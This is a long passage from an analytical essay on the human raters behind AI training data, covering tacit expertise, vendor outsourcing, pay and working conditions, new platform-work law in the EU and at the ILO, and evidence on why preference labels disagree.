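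A restrictive rating format can seem adequate because the data it produces doesn't show what raters had no way to record. For example, a radiologist may know that one scanner produces misleading images. If the radiologist can only mark each image as normal or abnormal, a developer who compares those marks with a model's won't learn about the scanner problem.

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle in social work, home care and teaching, where women do most of the work and others tend to underrate their skills. Designers and managers overestimate AI and underestimate the workers. They build a tool without understanding the job, test it in ways that favor the tool, and make workers use it. When the tool fails, they blame the workers, whose expertise then looks even less valuable.

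Their clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. But the social workers' training and the law required them to assess immediate danger. The agency collected their views only after developers had built the model. One worker said that people who reported problems with a score mostly got explanations of why the score was right.

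Kawakami and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where doctors could ignore tools they found useless, so designers had to find out what doctors needed. Home health aides had less power to refuse them, and a 2022 literature survey found only nine studies that offered technology to support these aides.

Kawakami and colleagues drew on existing studies and chose these three occupations because they had already done research with workers in each, so their account doesn't show how common such loops are. The workers were also users of AI tools, not raters, but the comparison is still useful. The social workers knew that the tool predicted the wrong thing, and a more accurate prediction of the same thing would not have helped. Raters can likewise discover that a rubric measures the wrong quality, but the developer will fix it only if someone reads their reports and is willing to change the rubric.

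### Learning without rules

Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Few people can explain how they recognize a face, to use Polanyi's example, yet software does it well because developers trained it on labeled photographs. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating work whose rules people can't state, and he discussed machine learning as a way around it.

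A preference label can transfer tacit knowledge in the same way. When the dietitian chooses between two meal plans, she expresses her judgment without having to explain it, and a model trained on thousands of such choices may learn to choose as she would. It can also learn from case reports and arguments between practitioners. On this view, a model may be able to learn a rule even if experts can't state it. A model that learns from results may even become better than the experts.

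*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides strong evidence for this. It tested research taste, which scientists usually learn by working with other scientists, on eight unpublished AI research problems. The model or person being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

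Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard, and measured efficiency by how quickly a researcher reached the expert's final score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needs about 17 hours to reach the score an expert reaches in 40.

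This test can show a model surpassing experts because it scores the results. *TASTE* scores agreement with experts, so a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The two findings may differ partly for this reason and partly because they come from different models.

But *TasteVal* also made the results unusually easy to learn from, because the model received a fast and reliable score after each experiment. On versions of four problems without that score, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, though the drop wasn't statistically significant and the experts had not faced this harder version. *TasteVal* also gave everyone the problem to solve, so it did not test how well they choose problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn consider an important part of taste.

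Some human habits were still better. In the attempts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Originality doesn't explain the experts' remaining strengths, because none of the human solutions included an invented component, and neither did any of 540 model solutions.

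Models can also recover part of what experts leave unsaid by turning examples of their work into written criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a judge at first scored a model's writing above that of human experts. Another model identified the judge's errors and revised its instructions. After four rounds, the judge scored the experts higher, including on papers not used in the revisions. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derived criteria from comments that experts had written in the margins of documents. These criteria were broader and more detailed than the initial rubric, and agreement with reference rubrics improved in four of six fields.

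### Where the examples come from

A defender of skilled raters can accept all this and reply that somebody has to supply the examples. Experts wrote both the papers that the writing judge needed and the margin comments. Practice also changes, so old examples go out of date. On this view, models can learn tacit knowledge but need practitioners to keep supplying it.

The reply fails where a developer can learn from results. No expert had to approve Opus 5.5's experiments, because each one produced a score. The same is true of programs with good tests and of many mathematics problems. But the effects of advice to a patient may appear months later, if anyone records them, and an answer that the patient likes may do harm. A developer then has little to learn from except practitioners' judgments and writing.

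The claim about renewal is also only partly right. Fresh examples are necessary only when practice changes in ways that nobody has written down, as Collins's collective knowledge does. When a profession publishes new guidelines, a model can read them. *FinAutoRubric* looks up the correct figures for the date a question concerns, so new company accounts don't require new work from experts.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect test of whether researchers know things about where their field is going that are not yet in print. It gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This fits the idea that researchers have such unpublished knowledge. But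 a whole community knows more than any one of its members, so an individual researcher might also have predicted the next year's papers poorly.

A more direct test would be to train one judge on dietitians' labels from 2024 and another on the same number from 2026, and give both the current guidelines. Practicing dietitians would then label new pairs. If the judge trained on recent labels agreed with them more often, some changes would be missing from both the older labels and the guidelines. If the two judges did equally well, the developer could keep using the old labels and pay dietitians only to repeat the test occasionally.

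## Outsourced data work and its conditions

AI laboratories buy much of their data work from vendors. A laboratory orders a quantity of labels by a certain date, and the vendor recruits, instructs, monitors and pays the people who produce them. A dietitian who compares meal plans for a laboratory may never speak to anyone who works there, and the laboratory may learn little about who produced its data.

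Some outsourcing chains pass through more than one company. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes how Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, each with its own terms, so two people can do the same job for Google with different pay and sick leave rights. The economist David Weil calls this a fissured workplace, in which the company at the top benefits from the work while its suppliers take on the obligations of an employer.

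### Both ends of a contract

According to Lambert, a small contract for preference labels, delivered weekly over about six weeks, costs about $500,000. The laboratory may throw out much of the early data, but it hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, the contract still runs, and the laboratory keeps collecting labels it may never use. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model, and regards this as a cost of doing business.

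Buyers have their own complaints. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Vendors also favor customers with large budgets or famous names. Lambert compares how they assign workers to customers with how laboratories schedule jobs on their computer clusters.

For raters, this cycle means work that starts and stops without warning. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine. People across the industry told him why the work pauses. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. After they finish a batch, the vendor stops the work while the laboratory checks how the data affects the model. The laboratory may then want something slightly different. If the new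 tasks take longer than the vendor assumed when setting its price, it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. After the next batch, the laboratory may have enough chemistry data or want only organic chemists.

Katya, a former content marketer who said ChatGPT had taken her job, started on a Mercor project that paused after two days. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for an apartment. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with the first meeting 45 minutes after she signed. On the first project, she never learned whose model she was training, because managers spoke only of "the client". Workers who do find out are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

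In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16. The company had removed most of the chat channels and the workers' ability to message each other directly. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't hire new people in those states, but those already on the project could continue.

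A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based contract work and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. A senior employee of a major data company said that laboratories withhold information about their plans from vendors, so vendors withhold information from workers.

Both explanations are plausible, since a laboratory can't know in the first week what its model will need in the fifth. But somebody has to bear the cost of that uncertainty. A vendor could pay raters a retainer for being available and include it in the price of the data, but as long as the raters are independent contractors, it can keep thousands of them waiting without paying them.

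### What American raters report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care.

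These hourly rates leave out unpaid time. About two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for periods without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. If that worker also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, the total is 37 hours of work and waiting at an average of $11.76 an hour. More than half of the respondents also took qualification tests without pay, and some passed a test and then got no work. Among contractors, 56% were not paid for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

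Most respondents (69%) had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that might last three hours. On one project at Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed.

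Only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for keeping the job completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier worker appealed to the support desk, got what looked like an automated reply, and regained access three months later because a friendly manager stepped in.

The percentages describe these 160 people and may not hold for American data workers in general. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The union is also campaigning to organize raters. Some figures differ slightly between passages, such as the share of independent contractors, which is given as both 23% and 19%.

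Journalists have heard similar accounts, though these too came from people who were willing to talk. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's interviews with ten people who train Google's AI, who described isolation and ever-tighter deadlines. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

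### Lower prices elsewhere

Scale AI has used separate subsidiaries for different kinds of labor. Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can write code in Spanish. Remotasks has paid about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours, according to an AFP report that Casilli excerpts in *New Report by AFP*. Ephantus Kanyugi, who helps lead an association of data labelers in Kenya, told AFP that people work up to 20 hours a day, develop eye and back problems, and sometimes don't get paid. One cent for hours of work is probably an extreme, since few people would keep accepting it. But workers who are paid by the task bear the risk that it will take far longer than expected.

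Payment by the task also makes workers compete for tasks. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist describes labeling data and checking Urdu and English text for Invisible Technologies, another vendor. She had taken the job to pay her bills. Her pay rose with the number of tasks she completed, and she found competing for them exhausting.

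Neither account gives typical earnings for a country. A fair comparison would need total earnings, all hours worked, including waiting time, and local living costs. Vendors have data on earnings and some of the hours, but rarely publish it.

### Why people stay

Many raters like the work, or at least the flexibility it gives them. Respondents to the American survey valued working from home and choosing their hours. Some were caring for children. Others were ill or disabled, including one who had left a campus job after repeated COVID infections. About a third reported a disability, though of the 42 who answered a question about accommodations, only three had any. Raters also said they took pride in improving answers and had become friends with colleagues they had never met in person.

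Some data workers earn good money. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Katya enjoyed writing prompts and criteria on her first project so much that she compared it to a real job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes some workers who have full-time jobs and do data work in their spare time. When a project is paused, they lose some extra income, but the 45% of respondents in the American survey who had no other job may be unable to pay their rent.

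Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said that treating excellent people "incredibly well" matters most in this market. Workers who joined early told Dzieza that the company paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. Former managers in the industry said vendors often start this way and become harsher as they compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If they are right, working conditions depend more on this competition than on how any one company wants to treat its workers.

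### Invisible labor

Sociologists use the term invisible labor for work that others depend on but don't notice or count as work. Arlene Kaplan Daniels applied the idea to housework and volunteering in her 1987 article *Invisible Work*. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri applied it to people who label images, check identities or moderate posts behind services that seem automatic. They use "ghost work" to describe the conditions that hide these people, so the term also covers skilled work, such as a physician writing rubrics under a confidentiality agreement.

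Online platforms help hide workers from buyers. Lilly Irani studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, where programmers can send tasks to people with a few lines of code, much as they would to a computer. In *The cultural work of microwork* (2015), she argued that this lets employers think of themselves as builders of technology instead of managers of a workforce.

Prestige separates the two groups further. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners, mainly in India, Africa and the United States. A remark by one of them became the first part of the paper's title, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. Practitioners earned publications and promotions for building models but little recognition for preparing data. They worked in fields such as health and farming, so the study shows a hierarchy within AI development generally, not specifically in laboratories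 that buy preference labels.

Critics can connect this to the cost view as follows:

1. A developer who holds the cost view compares labels by their price and their effect on test scores.
2. Unpaid waiting, unexplained suspensions and the worker's share of the price can all change without changing either figure.
3. Such a developer therefore has no reason to ask about them, and researchers who report only price and performance won't record them.
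4. Work that buyers don't ask about and researchers don't record remains invisible.

The second premise holds except where bad conditions also produce bad labels, which could lower the scores. Suppose a vendor cuts a rater's hourly pay from $21 to $16 and passes the whole saving on to the laboratory. The labor cost of each label falls by 24%. A better interface that let the rater finish each label in 24% less time at the old wage would lower it by the same amount. The laboratory's accounts would show the same improvement whether it came from the better interface or the pay cut.

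Even the vendor's records can leave work out. Mercor used software that tracked workers' computer activity to the second. One worker, afraid of losing his place if he exceeded the target time, switched the software off while he read the instructions and continued without pay when he ran over. The records would have shown the task completed on time, so a laboratory that asked how long it took would have been given too low a figure.

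The third premise covers only the reasons that the cost view supplies. A developer may also care about the law, its reputation or the workers. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, Anthropic commits to using only data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' well-being. The card doesn't give wages or the results of any checks, so it shows that a buyer can set conditions but not whether suppliers meet them.

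### Ordinary reasons for low pay

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that supply and demand for labor, rather than the cost view, explains raters' low pay. Many people can do basic rating from almost anywhere, and a weak job market makes them compete for it. Handshake, a job-search site and data vendor, reported in August 2025 that its postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Even a laboratory whose researchers admired every rater would find people willing to work at the going rate.

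Food delivery supports the skeptic, because customers meet the workers at the door every day and the work is still badly paid. Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earn less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage. Hidden work can also be well paid, since lawyers who train models under strict secrecy can earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

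Secrecy can weaken a rater's position in the market. Matthew McMullen, a longtime executive in the industry, told Dzieza that laboratories benefit because raters can't talk about their past work. A rater who can't name a client or describe a project has little to show the next employer, and raters who don't know who else is on a project will struggle to bargain together. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, which also favors the buyers. Companies create some of these market conditions through the contracts they write.

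In 2023, Google's search raters won their first raise with the union's support, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. This suggests that publicity and organizing may help raise pay, and the timing fits the critics' account. But one raise isn't enough to separate the effect of public pressure from that of employers generally having to pay more that year.

The skeptic is right about the basic wage, but the cost view better explains why a developer can buy labels for years without learning what the people who made them earned. That ignorance matters most for unpaid time and sudden dismissals, which the developer could forbid in its contracts if it knew about them and was willing to pay.

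### Sparing workers or displacing them

Critics of data work object both that it exposes workers to disturbing material and that AI will take their jobs. A defender of automation can fairly ask what a laboratory should do, since keeping the raters continues to harm them and replacing them with a model takes away their income.

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME (*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*) that OpenAI had hired the vendor Sama, whose workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to help train a filter to detect such text. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Some of the labelers said the material had damaged their mental health.

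In 2022, Sama ended the work eight months early. Managers told employees they didn't want to expose them to such content again, and employees replied that the job had supported their families. Sama moved most of them to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs, so they lost income just as they would have if a model had replaced them.

The case also shows that automation doesn't spare everyone from reading abusive text. People had to read it before a filter could learn to recognize it, and people will have to label new kinds of abuse and check what the filter misses.

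How much harm remains depends on how the vendor divides the work that is left. Suppose 50 people each read 200 disturbing passages a day, or 10,000 in total, and a model takes over 95% of them, leaving 500. If all 50 people stay and spend the rest of the day on other tasks, each reads 10 disturbing passages a day. If the vendor dismisses 48 of them, the other two each read 250, which is more than before.

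Worker groups mostly respond to the dilemma by trying to limit workers' exposure without reducing their income. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects through Accenture, proposes limiting work on sensitive content to six months to a year, after which the employer would have to move the worker to another role with equal pay. A model could also take over the harmful task, with the worker moved on the same terms. Letting workers opt out helps less if they lose hours by doing so. One Telus rater said that refusing sensitive content might leave no tasks, and 11% of the survey's respondents said they would be fired for not signing a consent form.

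When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked which benefits workers wanted, 63% chose paid wellness time and 35% chose the ability to opt out of sensitive work. About 62% said their employer offered no mental health services, and only 1% had a limit on their time with sensitive material. Some people choose this work, including a former victims' advocate who signs up for it because they know how to cope and think someone has to train the model.

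Savings from automation could cover the cost of severance and of equal pay after a transfer. Fifty raters on the survey's median pay and hours together earn $21,750 a week. If an employer replaced them all and gave each six weeks' severance, it would spend $130,500, which equals the wages it would save in six weeks. After that, it would keep the savings, minus the cost of the model. Contractors for Google's help service won six weeks' severance in a 2024 agreement with Accenture, along with 30 days' notice of layoffs and a ban on software that records keystrokes.

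Most rating involves no disturbing material, so automating it displaces workers without protecting them from harm. A linguist who wrote rubrics for a year told Dzieza that he used to find three or four questions a week that the model couldn't answer, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, compares such professionals to the independent weavers who had to take factory jobs when machines arrived. He suggests that people who produce data may need organizations like unions, with some collective ownership of the data, so that companies can't play them off against each other. Gray and Suri recommend, among other things, work records that people can take between platforms. This would help a linguist whose contract forbids him to describe his last year of work. It wouldn't give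 him a job if the model has already learned what he was hired to teach it, so severance and unemployment insurance matter even to people who enjoyed the work.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, addresses several of these problems. If a platform controls how people work, the law will presume that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms will have to tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to communicate and consult their representatives before changing the automated systems.

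A rater in Europe whose account was suddenly closed could then ask which person made the decision and contest it. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that platforms must declare work in the country where it is done, even if they are based elsewhere.

National governments had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into their own laws. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. As of December 1, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

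The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company until national law contains the same right. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive. Existing law offers some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

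American raters depend more on lawsuits, because independent contractors in the United States have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment benefits. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, arguing that the company controls them closely enough to make them employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. If the courts agree with the workers, vendors will have to pay for some time that is now unpaid.

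Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, points out that if workers win in one place, a data vendor can move the work to another with weaker rules. Uber can't do this because it needs drivers in the city where its passengers are. The European directive covers only work done in the EU, so it does not apply to a labeler in Nairobi, even if the customer is in Paris.

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, voted 406 to 8 to adopt Convention No. 193 on platform work, a treaty that could have a wider reach. It explicitly includes online data labeling and content moderation, as Human Rights Watch explains in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it. Their governments must take steps to classify workers correctly, and must protect the rights to organize and to a safe workplace even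 for people who remain self-employed.

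## Whether poor ratings come from the raters or from the job

Hurried and badly paid work may also make the labels less reliable. When raters disagree or contradict themselves, developers often take it as a reason to replace them with a model. But if a rushed job or vague instructions caused these problems, the developer could improve the job and keep the raters.

### Agreement in the early projects

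In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had freelancers pick the best of four texts, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. The freelancers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, according to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The researchers had designed the project and wanted it to work, so cheap labor can't explain all of the disagreement.

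*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites agreement of 76% at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic for later projects, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures are hard to compare because papers of the period sometimes reported how often raters agreed with each other and sometimes how often they agreed with researchers. The companies also recruited differently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, while *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that it did not filter workers by agreement. A company can raise its agreement rate by hiring people who already agree with it, even if no one rates more carefully.

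An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagree. Two raters will agree on 63% of pairs if each makes a random mistake about a quarter of the time:

$$0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$$

They will also agree on 63% if they never make a mistake, but opinion is unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 74%:

$$0.26 + \frac{0.74}{2} = 0.63$$

In the first case, more labels would average out the mistakes. In the second, there are no mistakes to remove.

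### Four causes of disagreement

Critics of human feedback usually attribute poor ratings to carelessness. One person in the PRISM dataset twice scored an answer that merely repeated the prompt, giving it 47 out of 100 once and 1 the other time. A careful reader would have noticed the failure both times.

Careful raters can still read a vague instruction differently. If the instruction is to choose the more "helpful" reply to someone who has just lost a job, one rater may look for information, another for sympathy and a third for practical steps. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so the developer needs to write a clearer instruction.

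Sometimes a rater has no settled opinion to report. Another person in PRISM scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Few people have firm views about such a greeting, but raters still have to give it a number.

The remaining cause is a difference in values. A prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. People who think it is wrong to hit an animal will still prefer the first answer, even with more pay, more time and better instructions.

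Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, estimated how common different causes of disagreement are in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly, played a part in 14% and 24%. Reward models trained on these labels still tended to score one answer clearly above the other, much as they did when raters agreed.

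The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, without asking the raters. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, the annotators sorted their own disagreements. They first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted it as agreement when they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid interpretations.

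### Asking the same person twice

When two raters disagree, a developer can't tell from their answers alone whether they hold different opinions or one of them has no opinion. The developer can learn more by asking one person the same question twice. Political scientists have long done this. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, many people's answers changed almost at random when interviewers came back later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied the idea to preference data.

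Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. In 44 of those, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four of the remaining cases to failures such as careless reading, and one to a real preference that was still unsettled.

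These 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so they don't show how often people lack an opinion. PRISM also showed people up to four answers side by side, so a greeting could have scored 100 beside three poor answers and 10 beside three better ones.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree.

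Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores on the theme vary as much as a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

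The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, though their abstract presents them as the amount by which filtering moves the mean. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. In an appendix that simulates panels of five raters, verdicts reversed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

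The ratio can also penalize good judgment. A rater who scores a mild question about self-harm 20 and a request for methods 95 has a high variance within that theme, though both scores may be sensible, while a rater who gives every prompt on the theme 95 looks perfectly consistent. The result therefore shows that verdicts depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the consistent raters are right.

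This is still a serious problem for anyone who treats human labels as reliable. If the less consistent raters are also more permissive, their errors don't cancel out, and a reward model may learn that a dangerous request is acceptable when worded in certain ways. Ghafouri and colleagues still don't recommend giving up human feedback. They think people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that even a weak preference can be useful if developers give it less weight. Replacing raters with a model judge wouldn't avoid the problem, because developers check such judges against human ratings.

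They propose testing the labels instead. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at $0.50 per label would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They also suggest letting raters answer "unsure" and asking about specific qualities, such as accuracy, instead of overall helpfulness. They haven't tested whether filtering or weighting labels this way produces a better reward model.

The PluriHarms data also suggests that the job matters more than the rater. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratios, the variance between themes was 0.036, while the variance between raters was only 0.008. Raters' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost nothing. Developers who want consistent labels would therefore gain little by screening raters for such traits, and might do better to look at what they ask raters to judge.

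### Can cheap work create the case for automation?

Critics of the cost view can go further and argue that it produces the evidence used to justify it:

1. To save money, developers and vendors limit raters' pay, time and instructions.
2. The raters produce worse labels than the same people would under better conditions.
3. Researchers compare labels made under such conditions with a model's, and the model does better.
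4. Developers conclude that people are worse raters than models and replace them.

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is a well-known example of the third step. It found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Trained research assistants supplied the correct answers. The result is a good reason to prefer ChatGPT to those crowdworkers for those tasks, but it doesn't show how well the crowdworkers would have done with the assistants' training.

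The second step is the hardest to establish, because it requires experiments that change the job and measure the effect on the labels. Most such experiments have used simpler tasks than judging a chatbot's answers.

The evidence that the job causes poor ratings is strongest for instructions. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people decide whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. People given only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help, were 74.9% accurate. Those given specific rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, were 85.6% accurate.

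People took 2.95 seconds per image under the rules and 2.56 under the standard. Dividing by accuracy gives 3.45 and 3.42 seconds per correct label, so the rules raised accuracy while adding almost no time per correct label. But a researcher had used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone who thought a ramp without a handrail was usable was marked wrong for reading the standard differently, not for being careless. The experiment therefore mostly shows how much disagreement a vague instruction can cause.

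Pay had a smaller effect. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50. They were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the rest, and took 27% longer per image. Other experiments on pay have had mixed results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), researchers randomly assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task, and higher pay led to better work. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses didn't improve labels, and others in which higher wages bought more labels but not better ones.

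The way workers are paid may explain some of this. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that higher pay and bonuses made them try harder, but one added that very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Raising the pay per task can therefore encourage speed unless workers also have enough time and a secure supply of work.

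Telling people the purpose of their work has had little effect on their accuracy. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), people marked cells in images, and some were told that the work would help medical researchers. Their accuracy rose by 3.9% in the United States, a borderline statistically significant result, and didn't change in India.

There is almost no direct evidence on how time pressure affects ratings. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent longer checking an AI's suggestions were more likely to "correct" things that were already right. But they chose how long to take, and uncertain people may both work slowly and overcorrect, so the result doesn't show what happens when a vendor halves the time for a task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for shifts in a rater's state during the work, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive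 labeling on preferences as an open question.

The best evidence on preference labels for chatbots comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The same annotators labeled three similar sets of answer pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model. The gain was 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on what each task required, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and leading language models.

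The annotators were the same, so their ability can't explain the differences. Reward models trained on the sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators' work, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.1 may mean little, but the gain of 3.2 is much larger. Some of that gain may have come from the language models the annotators consulted. The results support the claim that the job limits what raters can do, but they aren't evidence about pay or deadlines.

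### More labels or better ones

Even a developer who accepts all this has a limited budget and must choose between more labels and better ones. The entrance experiment gives a sense of the exchange rate. If three people work under the vague standard and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is correct

$$0.749^3 + 3 \times 0.749^2 \times 0.251 \approx 84.3\%$$

of the time. One person working under the rules is correct 85.6% of the time, so a developer could pay nearly three times as much for that person's label and still come out ahead. In practice, people who share a vague instruction are likely to share some mistakes, which makes the majority less accurate than this.

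The trade-off also affects which conversations people rate. Long conversations take more time to read, so a developer who wants many cheap labels will tend to leave them out, and the trained model may do worse in long conversations. A time limit that suits a two-line answer can have the same effect if raters only skim long conversations.

### Raters who use a chatbot

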